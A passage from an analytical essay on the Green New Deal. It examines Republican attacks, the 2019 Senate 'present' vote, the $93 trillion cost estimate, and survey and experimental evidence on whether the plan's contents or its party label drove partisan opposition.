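The office handled the mistake badly. On February 8 Robert Hockett, a law professor who was advising Ocasio-Cortez, told Fox News that the "unwilling to work" line must have come from a doctored document. He later admitted that this was wrong. Chakrabarti said that the staff had accidentally published an unfinished draft and that "what's in the resolution is the GND." Senator Cory Booker, campaigning for president in Iowa, likewise told voters that he had endorsed only the framework and the resolution, according to the Sun Journal.

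The hamburger became the most lasting symbol of Republican attacks on the Green New Deal. On February 12, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming predicted that cheeseburgers and milkshakes would "become a thing of the past." Other Republicans and conservative media warned that the plan threatened hamburgers and pickup trucks. Republicans who often watched Fox News were especially likely to oppose it. Six weeks after Barrasso's prediction, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon was still assuring the Senate that nobody would take away anyone's milkshake.

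Most of this material, including the cows, planes and nuclear plants, concerned the items that directly cut emissions, not the social program. A plan for net-zero emissions with no job guarantee, health care or housing would have been open to the same jokes, especially if its sponsors had released the same fact sheet. Only the line about people unwilling to work depended on bundling the social program with climate policy.

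The resolution's vagueness did contribute. Taylor quotes Rhiana Gunn-Wright of New Consensus, the think tank that worked on the plan, conceding that "we have definitely created a vacuum" for others to fill with their own assumptions. Gunn-Wright thought the risk was worth taking because the vagueness left time to bring in people from the communities most affected.

### McConnell's version and the Senate vote

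On February 13, six days after the launch, Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, introduced his own Green New Deal resolution, S.J. Res. 8. Its text, printed in that day's Congressional Record (2019), repeats the Democrats' wording almost line by line, including the job guarantee and the passages on systemic injustice. But while Markey's resolution expressed the opinion of one chamber, McConnell's was a joint resolution that would have made the Green New Deal "the policy of the United States" if both chambers had passed it and the President had signed it.

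McConnell, who opposed every part of the Green New Deal, made the change for a procedural reason. Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote* explained that under Senate rules, only a binding version could reach the floor without first going to committee. Committees would have held hearings where experts testified publicly about climate change. Republicans instead wanted a wedge issue for the 2020 elections, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*.

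On March 26, 2019, the Senate voted on whether to end debate on a motion to take up the Green New Deal, not on the motion or the resolution itself. Ending debate, called cloture, needed 60 votes. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2019) lists no senators in favor, 57 against and 43 "present," the answer of a member who attends but declines to vote yes or no.

The 57 were the Senate's 53 Republicans, three Democrats (Doug Jones of Alabama, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona) and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Some accounts wrongly treat all 57 as Republicans. The other 42 Democrats and Bernie Sanders answered "present," including Markey and every presidential candidate who had cosponsored his resolution.

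Democrats gave two reasons for voting "present." They called the vote a "sham" because McConnell had allowed no hearings or amendments and meant to vote against his own measure. They also wanted to stay united. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada accused Republicans of a cynical attempt to divide the party, and EcoWatch's *Senate Dems Vote 'Present' on Green New Deal to Foil McConnell's Ploy* described the "present" votes as a way to stop Republicans from exploiting disagreements among Democrats. Democrats did disagree about the Green New Deal. Ben Cardin of Maryland, who voted "present," told the Senate that it had support but no consensus.

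Voting "present" kept Democrats united, but Republicans attacked them for it. John Cornyn of Texas called the vote a "copout," and Barrasso said Democrats were running away from a plan they had just endorsed. Cornyn also described the resolution as including Medicare for All and free college, neither of which it names, and joked that it might as well have included free beer and pizza. This was an example of the critics' first mechanism, because Cornyn was using time in a climate debate to talk about health care and college fees.

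Two other events that afternoon count against the idea that narrower proposals would have fared better. Tom Carper of Delaware asked the Senate to pass a resolution stating that climate change is real, that people contribute to it, and that Congress should act. It had no social content. Barrasso objected, which was enough to block it, but minutes later he told the Senate that he believed all three points. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, then asked for a select committee on climate change, and Barrasso blocked that too, because existing committees covered the subject.

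Senators often block surprise requests from the other party, so this was a weak test. Barrasso could also point to bipartisan laws on nuclear power and carbon capture, though these were narrow and helped industries that Republicans liked. Schumer claimed a small victory because McConnell had just told reporters for the first time that climate change was real and caused by people.

Republicans also wanted a vote in the House, where Democrats had the majority. Ken Buck of Colorado drafted an *Amendment to H.R. 9* (Buck, 2019) that would have added the resolution's text to a Democratic bill to keep the United States in the Paris climate agreement. On May 1, Jody Hice of Georgia filed a discharge petition, which brings a measure to the floor without committee approval if 218 members sign. The petition led to no vote, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) lists the measure as dead.

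### Where the $93 trillion came from

On February 25, 2019, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, published *The Green New Deal*, a cost estimate covering six items from 2020 to 2029. The group's president, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, had directed the Congressional Budget Office under President George W. Bush.

| Item | Estimated cost | Relation to decarbonization |
|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon electricity grid | $5.4 trillion | Direct |
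| High-speed rail in place of air travel | $1.3 to $2.7 trillion | Direct |
| Housing, mainly energy upgrades | $1.6 to $4.2 trillion | Mostly direct |
| Job guarantee | $6.8 to $44.6 trillion | Separate |
| Universal health care | $36 trillion | Separate |
| Access to fresh food | $1.5 billion | Separate |

American Action Forum's *AAF Experts Analyze Proposals in Green New Deal* (2019) estimated the total cost at about $51 trillion to $93 trillion, with $8.3 to $12.3 trillion for the "green agenda" and $42.8 to $80.6 trillion for the "economic agenda." Jobs, health care and food made up 87 percent of the high estimate, which Republicans quoted as the price of a climate plan.

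Most of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from one assumption about the job guarantee. In the low estimate, the program employs people who were out of work or wanted more hours. In the high estimate, everyone earning less than $625 a week also leaves their employer for a government job, which adds nearly $38 trillion.

The health care figure has a different problem. The analysts assumed that all spending on health insurance would move to the federal budget, so much of the $36 trillion would replace premiums and bills that people and employers already pay. They based the figure on an estimate of Sanders's 2016 plan. They also priced enough high-speed rail to make flying unnecessary, an aim in the fact sheet but not in the resolution. They acknowledged that several items overlapped.

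Holtz-Eakin called the study "a sincere but a heroic estimate of a not very well-specified proposal," according to Politico, and added, "We never added it up." The report gave no total, but Holtz-Eakin had added up both ends of the range in an American Action Forum newsletter, *Analyzing the Green New Deal*. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, told E&E News that any estimate would be "exceptionally speculative" until someone wrote actual policies.

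Republican politicians dropped the caveats and the lower figure. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa brought a poster to the Senate floor claiming that the plan would cost more than the government had spent since 1789. *Ernst uses flabby $93 trillion estimate for Green New Deal* (Kertscher, 2019) rated this false, partly because the comparison ignored inflation and economic growth. Barrasso converted the total into $65,000 per family per year. The think tank expected a low-carbon grid to add about $295 a year to an average household's electricity bills, so a plan limited to clean electricity would have given Republicans a much smaller number to cite.

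A larger cost figure may not have persuaded more people, though. In *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green (2022) surveyed 2,008 American adults in March and April 2019. Each person read descriptions of six climate policies, with no cost or a low, medium or high cost assigned at random. Support for a green jobs guarantee was 49 percent with no cost shown and 48 percent with the highest cost. Support clearly fell for only one policy, a fund to help communities adapt to extreme weather, from 52 percent to about 41 percent.

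The experiment cannot show whether attacking a policy's cost works, because everyone who read about a Democratic policy also read a Republican criticism of it, for example that it would waste taxpayers' money and add to the debt. Even the people who saw no figure had therefore read the cost attack. The results do suggest that the size of the number matters little.

### From the 2020 campaign to the "Green New Scam"

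Republicans kept using the material from early 2019. Trump rounded the cost up to $100 trillion in a speech in March. State parties used the material too, and PolitiFact listed a Virginia Republican web page, still online in late September, about Democrats "getting rid of farting cows and airplanes." Trump was still talking about cows during the 2020 campaign, and PolitiFact again pointed out that the resolution did not mention them.

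By then the Democratic nominee was Joe Biden, whose own climate plan would have cost about $2 trillion. His website called the Green New Deal a "crucial framework," but in the first presidential debate he said he did not support it. Trump still attacked him over it and repeated the $100 trillion figure. Biden's partial endorsement made it easy to link him to the Green New Deal.

After the election, Republicans applied the name to things unrelated to the resolution. When a winter storm caused blackouts across Texas in February 2021, Governor Greg Abbott told Fox News that the outages showed how deadly the Green New Deal would be. Congress had not enacted any of it, and Texas got most of its electricity from fossil fuels.

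Trump later called it the "Green New Scam." In a September 2024 speech to the Economic Club of New York, he promised to end it and to take back unspent money from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he signed an executive order with a section called "Terminating the Green New Deal," which paused spending under the Inflation Reduction Act and the 2021 infrastructure law. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel more than $15 billion of infrastructure money as "Green New Scam" funds, and Republicans used the same phrase that summer as they repealed clean energy tax credits. In October the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced cuts of nearly $8 billion to energy projects under the same label. At Davos in January 2026, Trump applied the phrase to Europe's wind farms.

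Neither the Inflation Reduction Act nor the infrastructure law contained the resolution's social program. The Inflation Reduction Act did join climate policy to some other subjects: it lowered some drug prices, extended help with health insurance and gave larger tax credits to companies that paid prevailing wages. But it had no job guarantee, no universal health care and no new right to organize. The infrastructure law is the better test. It paid for roads, power lines and vehicle chargers, and 19 Republican senators, including McConnell, voted for it, but Trump gave it the same name as the Inflation Reduction Act.

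Slow Boring's *After the Green New Deal* calls the plan a byword for progressive excess but also a serious attempt to solve a real problem, which is that working-class voters do not want to bear local costs for global benefits. The plan assumed low inflation and low interest rates, which both ended after 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* describes a broader Democratic turn toward "cheap energy," including advice from one progressive think tank to talk less about climate change. Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders did not follow that advice and kept "Green New Deal" in the title of their 2026 public housing bill.

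### Would Republicans have attacked a narrower plan?

Defenders of the Green New Deal can reply that Republicans would have attacked any climate plan from Democrats. The 2009 cap-and-trade bill supports this view. It had no job guarantee or health care program, and it relied on a market method that John McCain had backed a year earlier as the Republican candidate for president. Republican leaders still called it "cap and tax" and a "national energy tax."

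Republicans also used a misleading figure, claiming that the bill would cost each household about $3,100 a year. They had based it on a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but John Reilly, who co-wrote the study, wrote to tell them they had misread it. The Congressional Budget Office put the average net cost per household in 2020 at about $175. Much the same happened with the American Action Forum's estimate ten years later. Benegal and Green trace the use of economic costs as an argument against environmental laws back to the Reagan years.

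Their survey supports the same conclusion. Support for a Democratic plan to require clean electricity was 69 percent among Democrats and 31 percent among Republicans, a gap of 38 points. For the green jobs guarantee, a social policy, the gap was 39 points. If social policy had been what drove Republicans away, that gap should have been much larger. However, the survey named the party behind every policy, so it cannot show how people would have judged the two policies without a party label.

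The critics' favorite alternative, a carbon tax with dividends, also faced partisan division. When Benegal and Green presented it as a Republican plan that Democrats criticized, 53 percent of Republicans supported it, but only 39 percent of Democrats did. The idea gained little support in Congress, although former Republican officials had designed it. Hardly any Republican officeholders had supported Washington State's 2016 proposal for a revenue-neutral carbon tax.

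Still, the 2009 bill did better among Republicans than the resolution. Eight House Republicans voted for the bill, which passed 219 to 212 and would have failed without them. No Republican sponsored the resolution. But the parties moved much further apart on climate change between the two, and voting for a bill is different from sponsoring a statement of aims, so the difference cannot be attributed to bundling alone.

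The critics have a stronger case when they claim only that the social items made the plan a bigger target and accounted for most of the $93 trillion. Republicans would have attacked any large Democratic climate plan. The name may have done the most lasting damage. The label "cap and tax" faded after the 2009 bill died, but Democrats kept the Green New Deal's name in use by reintroducing the resolution, and Republicans could attach that name to a law that paid for power lines and vehicle chargers.

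## Did the contents or the party label divide opinion?

To separate the effects of the Green New Deal's contents from those of its party label, researchers need either a survey taken before most people knew whose plan it was or an experiment that changes only the label. Both exist, and they provide good evidence that the label matters but much less evidence about the effect of the contents.

### Two surveys, four months apart

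The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and its partner center at George Mason University surveyed 966 registered voters between November 28 and December 11, 2018, about two months before the resolution came out, according to Business Insider's *Conservative Republicans have heard a lot about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's Green New Deal* (2019). Of those voters, 82 percent had heard "nothing at all" about a Green New Deal.

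The researchers therefore gave everyone a short description of the plan before asking for an opinion. It attributed the plan to "some members of Congress," according to Green Matters' *New Poll Shows Support for the Green New Deal* (2018), so voters saw the plan's name but no party. Door County Pulse's *By the Numbers* gives most of the rest of the description, which said the plan would create jobs and strengthen the economy by speeding up the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. All electricity would come from clean, renewable sources within ten years. The country would also upgrade its grid, buildings and transport, use energy more efficiently, pay for research into green technology, and train people for jobs in the green economy. After reading this, 81 percent of voters supported the plan, including 92 percent of Democrats, 88 percent of independents and 64 percent of Republicans.

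The researchers surveyed another 1,097 registered voters between March 29 and April 9, 2019. By then the resolution had come out, Republicans had spent weeks ridiculing the fact sheet, and the Senate had held its vote. The share of voters who had heard at least a little about the plan had risen from 17 to 59 percent. *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) reported that Republicans had become much more familiar with the plan and much more opposed to it. Democrats' support stayed high regardless of how much they had heard.

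| Support for the Green New Deal | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | about 92% (estimate) |
| Republicans | 64% | about 44% (estimate) |
| Partisan gap | 28 points | about 48 points (estimate) |
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans who watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

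Most of the subgroup figures come from Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*, and Grist gives the 54 percent for frequent Fox viewers. The April party totals are estimates that combine these subgroups. Gizmodo's *Thanks to Fox News, Republicans Now Hate the Green New Deal* reports that frequent Fox viewers were 35 percent of Republican voters, and weighting by that share puts overall Republican support at about 44 percent. Combining conservative and moderate Republicans gives almost the same result. Among Democrats, 96 percent of liberals and 88 percent of moderates supported the plan in April. Courthouse News reported a larger drop of 25 points among all Republicans, but this is the same as the drop among conservative Republicans, so the reporter may have confused the two groups.

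The April survey used a new group of voters, according to Courthouse News, and Pacific Standard was wrong to describe a single panel whose members answered twice. The method notes in the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) confirm that the samples could not have overlapped. Until December 2018 nobody could take the survey more than once. From April 2019 people could return, but the researchers excluded anyone from the two most recent surveys. The results therefore show that Republicans as a group became less favorable, but not which individuals changed their minds.

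A change in the question could also have contributed to the drop. Pacific Standard mentions the description only in connection with the December survey. If the researchers left it out in April, voters were judging whatever they had heard about the plan instead of a list of clean energy projects. The April survey probably did include it, because 85 percent of the Republicans who had heard nothing about the plan still supported it, and it seems unlikely that so many would support a plan they knew only by name.

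### What the drop in Republican support can show

The December description included job training and items that cut emissions directly, but no job guarantee, universal health care or housing program. The later drop in Republican support therefore cannot show that the resolution's social items drove Republicans away, because Republicans had never supported those items. The 64 percent figure also does not show that most Republicans once supported the Green New Deal that Ocasio-Cortez and Markey introduced, although news reports often treated it that way.

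The drop doesn't rule out the social items as a cause either. Between December and April, a Republican voter could have learned that the plan came from Democrats, that it included health care for everyone, or that it would supposedly ban hamburgers. This news all came within the same few weeks, so two surveys cannot separate its effects.

The pollsters expected the drop. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) noted in January that the question had not linked the plan to either party, and that Republicans are less likely to support a proposal when they know Democrats made it. John Kotcher, one of the George Mason researchers, told The Real News Network that many respondents probably did not know the plan's details or that it came from Democrats. They had also heard no Republican arguments against it. He called the result "probably the high watermark" for Republican support.

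The news coverage is some evidence that the label divided opinion. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, analyzed Fox News segments about the Green New Deal from mid-February. Grist reported that more than half of them did not mention climate change, and that most of the discussion was about which side was winning politically. Regular viewers would have learned more about whose plan it was than about what it would do. But Grist also reported that Tucker Carlson's show presented the plan as an excuse to bring in socialism, which is an attack on its contents.

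Morning Consult did ask about the contents in an early poll of 1,914 registered voters, taken from February 15 to 19, about a week after the resolution came out. According to its *Green New Deal Proponents Not Uniformly Behind a Broadened Platform*, 72 percent of Democrats supported the resolution and 56 percent of Republicans opposed it. Asked whether a Green New Deal should include social and economic policies or deal only with climate change, 28 percent of all voters wanted the broad version, 32 percent wanted the narrow one, and 40 percent were unsure. Even among the plan's supporters, 37 percent wanted it to focus on climate.

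Yet 49 percent of the same voters told Morning Consult they favored including workers' rights and union jobs, while 28 percent were against it. People can like an item and still think it belongs in another bill. The poll therefore gives some support to both advocates and critics of bundling, but it cannot show whether anyone opposed the resolution because of its social items.

### Why the Fox News figures do not prove cause

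The widest differences in the April survey were between Republicans who had followed the story and those who had not. Support was 4 percent among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the plan and 85 percent among those who had heard nothing. It was 22 percent among Republicans who often watched Fox and 56 percent among other Republicans. In the week before the Senate vote, Fox ran more prime-time segments on the Green New Deal than CNN and MSNBC combined.

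Gustafson and colleagues warned against concluding that Fox turned Republicans against the plan, because people who watch Fox often may also follow politics more closely and hear the same criticism from other conservative sources. Courthouse News reported that the team gave a similar caution in the version it published in *Nature Climate Change* that November, and mentioned Republicans' existing views of socialism as another possible influence. The team also pointed out that people who watch more Fox are more likely to disagree with climate scientists, even after researchers control for demographics, ideology and general news exposure, but that finding is about belief in climate science, not support for this plan.

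In December, when few voters had heard of the plan, Republicans who often watched Fox were already 17 points less favorable toward it than other Republicans. Some of the gap between the two groups in April therefore had nothing to do with coverage of the resolution.

In December, when most voters had heard nothing about the plan, 64 percent of Republicans supported it. In April, support was 85 percent among Republicans who had still heard nothing. If hearing about the plan were all that mattered, the two rates should have been about the same. The Republicans who missed four months of news about it were probably less political, and more open to the idea, than the party as a whole. The 81-point difference between the best- and least-informed Republicans therefore overstates how much the news changed minds.

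Even if Fox had a large effect on its frequent viewers, that would not explain most of the drop in Republican support. Support fell by 32 points among frequent viewers and by 15 points among other Republicans, a difference of 17 points. Because frequent viewers were only about a third of the party, this extra loss accounts for about 6 of the 20 points Republicans lost overall. Fox may also have influenced other Republicans indirectly, through friends or through politicians who repeated its stories, but the surveys cannot measure that.

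### An experiment on the name

An experiment avoids many of these problems, because participants are randomly assigned to hear the label or not. In *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (2022), Kathryn McConnell, then a researcher at Yale, tested the plan's name on 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states. The survey ran from late February to early April 2021, two years after the resolution came out.

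She randomly assigned each person one of three wordings. The first group read about an unnamed policy that would "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure." The second group read the same words with the policy named as the Green New Deal. The third group also saw the name, after a sentence saying that climate change would bring water shortages, wildfire damage and heat waves to the West. Everyone rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive), with 4 as neutral.

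Adding the name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.86. McConnell also expresses this drop as 9.1 percentage points, which is 0.64 divided by seven, not the fall in the share of people supporting the policy.

| Average support, from 1 to 7 | Unnamed policy | Named as the Green New Deal | Named, with local climate effects |
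|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Republicans | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Others | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The name clearly reduced support among Republicans, while the small drop among Democrats could have been chance. The sentence about local climate damage may have raised support slightly, but McConnell could not rule out chance there either.

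This is the best direct evidence that the name reduced support for the plan, since the contents were the same for everyone. But the gap between the parties was already 3.0 points when nobody mentioned the Green New Deal, and the name added only 0.6, so about five sixths of the final gap existed without it. Republicans on average rated the unnamed policy below neutral, although it had no job guarantee, health care or housing.

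Only 0.9 percent of the people in the sample completed the survey. This does not bias the comparison between the three groups, because respondents were randomly assigned to them. But respondents may follow politics more closely than people who didn't answer, and react more strongly to a famous name. McConnell therefore reports the effects for the respondents only, though she argues that the results probably apply more widely. She cites a project that repeated 27 survey experiments with less representative samples and got similar findings.

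It is less clear what the name meant to people. McConnell interprets it as a party cue, but by 2021 "the Green New Deal" could have made people think of many things, including Ocasio-Cortez, the $93 trillion estimate, a job guarantee and cows. Someone who disliked the name because it brought government health care to mind was reacting to the contents, even though the question did not mention them.

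The "others" in the table are a reason to doubt that only party mattered. They were independents who leaned toward neither party and people who did not state a party. They had no obvious reason to reject a plan for being Democratic, yet their support fell by 0.56 points in McConnell's main analysis, compared with 0.93 for Republicans. She could not explain why the effect was so large. The name may have become unpopular in its own right.

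### What a party's endorsement can do

Benegal and Green avoided the name problem by leaving "Green New Deal" out of their 2019 survey and naming the parties instead. The survey, published as a journal article in December 2024, is the one that found people largely indifferent to the size of a policy's cost. It presented four of its six policies as endorsed by Democrats and criticized by Republicans, and reversed the parties for the other two.

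| Policy | Endorsed by | Support among Democrats | Support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green jobs guarantee | Democrats | 66% | 27% |
| Clean electricity requirement | Democrats | 69% | 31% |
| Fund for adapting to extreme weather | Democrats | 66% | 25% |
| Planting and protecting forests | Democrats | 74% | 44% |
| Carbon tax with dividends | Republicans | 39% | 53% |
| Research on nuclear power and carbon capture | Republicans | 39% | 59% |

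Support followed the endorsements in every case. Fewer than 40 percent of Democrats supported either Republican policy, even though Democrats worry much more about climate change than Republicans do. Cost made little difference within either party. Only two of 36 comparisons showed a significant change, about as many as chance alone would produce.

But the experiment is weaker evidence about party labels than it first appears, because Benegal and Green randomized the cost of each policy but not its sponsor. Nobody read about a Republican jobs guarantee or a Democratic research program for nuclear power. Republicans may have preferred nuclear research because their party endorsed it or because they like nuclear power. Benegal and Green also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were following their own party or opposing the other one.

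A comparison with the Yale and George Mason surveys partly fills this gap. In December 2018, those researchers asked about a carbon fee with equal dividends for every citizen, without naming a party. Seventy-eight percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans supported it. A few months later, Benegal and Green presented a very similar policy as a Republican idea that Democrats criticized. Support was then 14 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, instead of 39 points lower.

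The two surveys differ in other ways. Benegal and Green offered a neutral answer and did not count it as support, which lowers every figure, and their sample was less representative. Neither difference easily explains why Republican support rose while Democratic support halved. The sponsor probably explains much of this, along with the Democrats' criticism that the policy was too weak. If so, a party label can reverse the usual partisan gap on a climate policy, at least when people first hear about the policy in a survey.

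### The gap on climate before 2019

Congress passed the main clean air and water laws of the 1970s with large bipartisan majorities. According to Benegal and Green, politicians and voters have divided along party lines over climate change since the late 1990s, after the United States failed to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions.

In the Yale and George Mason survey of December 2018, 84 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. That 60-point gap was more than twice the gap in support for the Green New Deal as the researchers had described it. Republicans were much more likely to support the described plan than to call global warming a high priority, perhaps because the description began with jobs and the economy and never mentioned global warming.

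The same researchers repeated many of their questions in April 2020. *Politics & Global Warming* (2020), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, lets readers compare answers about the Green New Deal with answers to other climate questions.

| Partisan gap, in points | December 2018 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The Green New Deal | 28 | 47 |
| Regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant | 33 | 36 |
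| Carbon fee with dividends | 39 | 34 |
| Tax rebates for efficient vehicles and solar panels | 24 | 17 |
| Global warming as a high priority | 60 | 61 |

Only the gap on the Green New Deal grew substantially, so what happened to the plan in 2019 was specific to it and not part of a general Republican turn against climate policy. The plan also doesn't seem to have turned Republican voters against all climate action, as critics feared, although people who support a policy in a survey may not vote for a candidate or press Congress to act because of it.

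The Yale and George Mason survey of April 2026 reports results separately for the wings of each party. Weighting these by the size of each wing gives a gap between the parties of about 59 points on making global warming a priority and about 31 points on regulating carbon dioxide. Both gaps are almost the same as in December 2018, after more than seven years of Republican attacks on the Green New Deal.

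This stability suggests another explanation for the drop in Republican support. In late 2018 the Green New Deal was unusual among climate proposals because most people did not yet know it was a partisan issue. As they learned more about it, opinion moved toward the existing partisan divide on climate policy. The name and the social items may both have sped up this shift, but an ambitious climate plan without either could have divided opinion about as much.

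In the 2026 survey, researchers asked about moving the whole economy from fossil fuels to 100 percent clean energy by 2050. The question included no job guarantee and did not mention the Green New Deal. Support was 93 percent among liberal Democrats and 31 percent among conservative Republicans, almost the same as the 96 and 32 percent for the Green New Deal in April 2019. The overall gap between the parties was a little over 50 points.

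### Polls since 2020

Pollsters now ask about the Green New Deal less often. The executive summary of the April 2026 survey lists dozens of climate policies but does not mention the plan by name. Data for Progress, the progressive think tank that had polled for the plan's supporters in 2018, polled on it again five years after the resolution came out. Adcox and Fraser reported in *The Green New Deal Is Still Incredibly Popular* that 65 percent of voters supported a Green New Deal after reading a description, including 85 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of independents and 45 percent of Republicans.

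The 40-point gap is smaller than the 47-point gap of April 2020, but the two polls used different wording and methods, so the parties did not necessarily move closer together. Adcox and Fraser also showed voters arguments for and against the plan, after which support dropped to 59 percent, with 31 percent siding with the opponents. The drop was fairly small, but reading two short statements in a survey is very different from living through the 2019 campaign.

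Surveys that leave out both the name and the party show more agreement. In September 2026 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *In Battleground States and Districts, People Agree on What To Do*, which covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. It reports that in every one, large majorities of both parties supported a goal of cutting emissions by 2 percent a year. Majorities of both parties also favored tax incentives for clean energy and a minimum share of clean power for electric companies.

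Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats also wanted the government to give financial help and job training to fossil fuel workers who lose their jobs. The resolution's measures to compensate affected workers, such as pay and benefit parity, have the same purpose. So Republican voters do not seem to reject every economic item that comes with a climate plan.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Yale and George Mason survey five months earlier, in which only 11 percent of conservative Republicans and 36 percent of other Republicans called global warming a high priority. The results probably differ in part because the Maryland researchers asked about air pollution along with greenhouse gases. In their surveys, 79 percent of Republicans nationally wanted the government to make reducing air pollution a high priority. The term "global warming" may itself be a party cue, in which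 case even a climate poll that mentions neither party can never be entirely free of party labels.

### How the contents might determine the label

Critics of bundling can accept that the label caused most of the Green New Deal's loss of support and still argue that the contents made the label partisan. Ocasio-Cortez and Markey's resolution included a job guarantee and stronger unions, which may be why no Republican cosponsored it and why people came to associate it with "socialism". A plan for clean electricity alone might have won a few Republican sponsors, leaving voters without a clear party cue. On this view, the social items reduced support indirectly, and an experiment that added or removed the name in 2021 could not detect that effect because the name was already partisan.

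The 2009 cap-and-trade bill counts partly against this argument, because it had no social program and Republicans still gave it a hostile name. But when Trump called the infrastructure law a "Green New Scam," he was adapting the Green New Deal's name, so a broad plan's reputation can spread to a law with different contents.

A better test would use a made-up program with an unfamiliar name, so that it has no reputation. Half of the respondents would read about clean electricity alone, and the other half about clean electricity with a job guarantee and universal health care. The researchers would also randomly name Democrats, Republicans, both parties or nobody as the sponsor. People who saw no sponsor would guess which party was behind the plan.

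If the critics are right that people infer the party label from a bill's contents, people should be more likely to guess that Democrats wrote the broad version than the narrow one, and Republicans should like the broad version less. Naming sponsors from both parties should then win most of those Republicans back. If it does not, they object to the social items themselves. And if Democratic sponsorship lowers Republican support for the narrow version to the same level as for the broad one, removing the social items from a Democratic bill would gain it little Republican support.

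Such a study would need more than 6,000 Republicans, nearly 800 in each of the eight groups, to detect a 10-point difference between two kinds of sponsor in how much the social items reduce support for the plan. Kathryn McConnell's study had 1,203 participants across all parties.

Even a study of that size would leave out the politicians, who give a plan its party label. Researchers could send each state legislator either the narrow or the broad version of a real draft bill, chosen at random, and count how many Republicans offer to cosponsor each version.

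## Do added economic and social policies gain or lose support?

Two American experiments randomly varied the contents of climate proposals to see how additions affected public support. In one, economic policies such as a job guarantee made climate packages clearly more popular. In the other, no addition raised support and two lowered it. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers tested mostly different policies and measured support differently.

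### Packages put together at random

In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) surveyed 2,476 Americans about 40 climate, economic and social policies. The online survey ran in the summer of 2019, a few months after the Senate vote on the Green New Deal, and included two conjoint experiments, in which people judge packages whose parts vary at random. Bergquist showed what could go into a package in *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change*, a talk to state legislators in October 2019.

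| Part of the package | Options |
|---|---|
| Economic policy | Job guarantee, unionized clean energy jobs, retraining for fossil fuel workers, or none |
| Social policy | Affordable housing, $15 minimum wage, health insurance, free college, or none |
| Carbon tax | Revenue paid out as dividends, revenue invested, revenue-neutral, or no tax |
| Size | $100 billion, $250 billion or $500 billion a year |
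| Cost | $10, $35 or $55 a month |
| Sponsor | Democrats, or both parties |

These options make 1,440 possible packages, too many for one person to read. The options in each package are chosen at random, so packages with a job guarantee are otherwise much like those without one. If people favor the packages with the guarantee more often, the guarantee is the reason.

The three political scientists summarized their results in The Washington Post in June 2020, in an article that Common Dreams (2020) quoted at length. Including an economic policy raised support by an average of 12 percentage points, and a social policy raised it by 11. Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of the paper put the gains from the three economic policies at between 6 and 14 points. Democrats liked these policies more than Republicans did, but none of the three measurably reduced Republican support. Linking climate policy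 to economic and social issues was particularly effective among people of color.

Two of the social policies, government-run health insurance for everyone and free college, did make packages less popular among Republicans, though they made them more popular overall. Bergquist titled the slide of results "Not all bundles are winners." In an earlier essay, Stokes and Mildenberger were less careful, writing that adding economic and social policy expands support "even among Republicans." The later claim, that economic measures do not drive Republicans away, fits the results better.

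The study's design probably made the additions look more popular than they would be in practice. The study assigned each package's price at random, so a package with a job guarantee cost no more on average than one without. The 12 points therefore measure the appeal of an economic policy that adds nothing to the price, whereas the job guarantee was the largest item in the American Action Forum's high estimate of the Green New Deal's cost. Some packages also had sponsors from both parties, unlike the real resolution, and Bergquist told the legislators that bipartisan sponsorship mattered particularly to Republicans.

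The baseline was also broader than the newspaper article suggested. The article compared packages with economic policies to packages with "only climate reforms", but the design on Bergquist's slide varied economic and social policies separately. If every option was equally likely, four out of five packages without an economic policy still had a social one. The 12 points would then mostly measure the effect of adding a job guarantee, union jobs or retraining to a package that already had a social policy.

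Bergquist and colleagues also asked directly about bundling. They told respondents that some members of Congress wanted policies on climate change alone, while others wanted climate policy to be part of a broader program on issues "such as jobs, education, and healthcare." Of the respondents, 68 percent chose the broader program, 18 percent chose climate policy alone, and 14 percent chose neither. No such majority appeared in Morning Consult's poll that February, but many of its respondents were unsure. Bergquist's question seems to have had no "unsure" answer, so people without a view had to pick an approach or reject both.

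### When people prefer the package but not the principle

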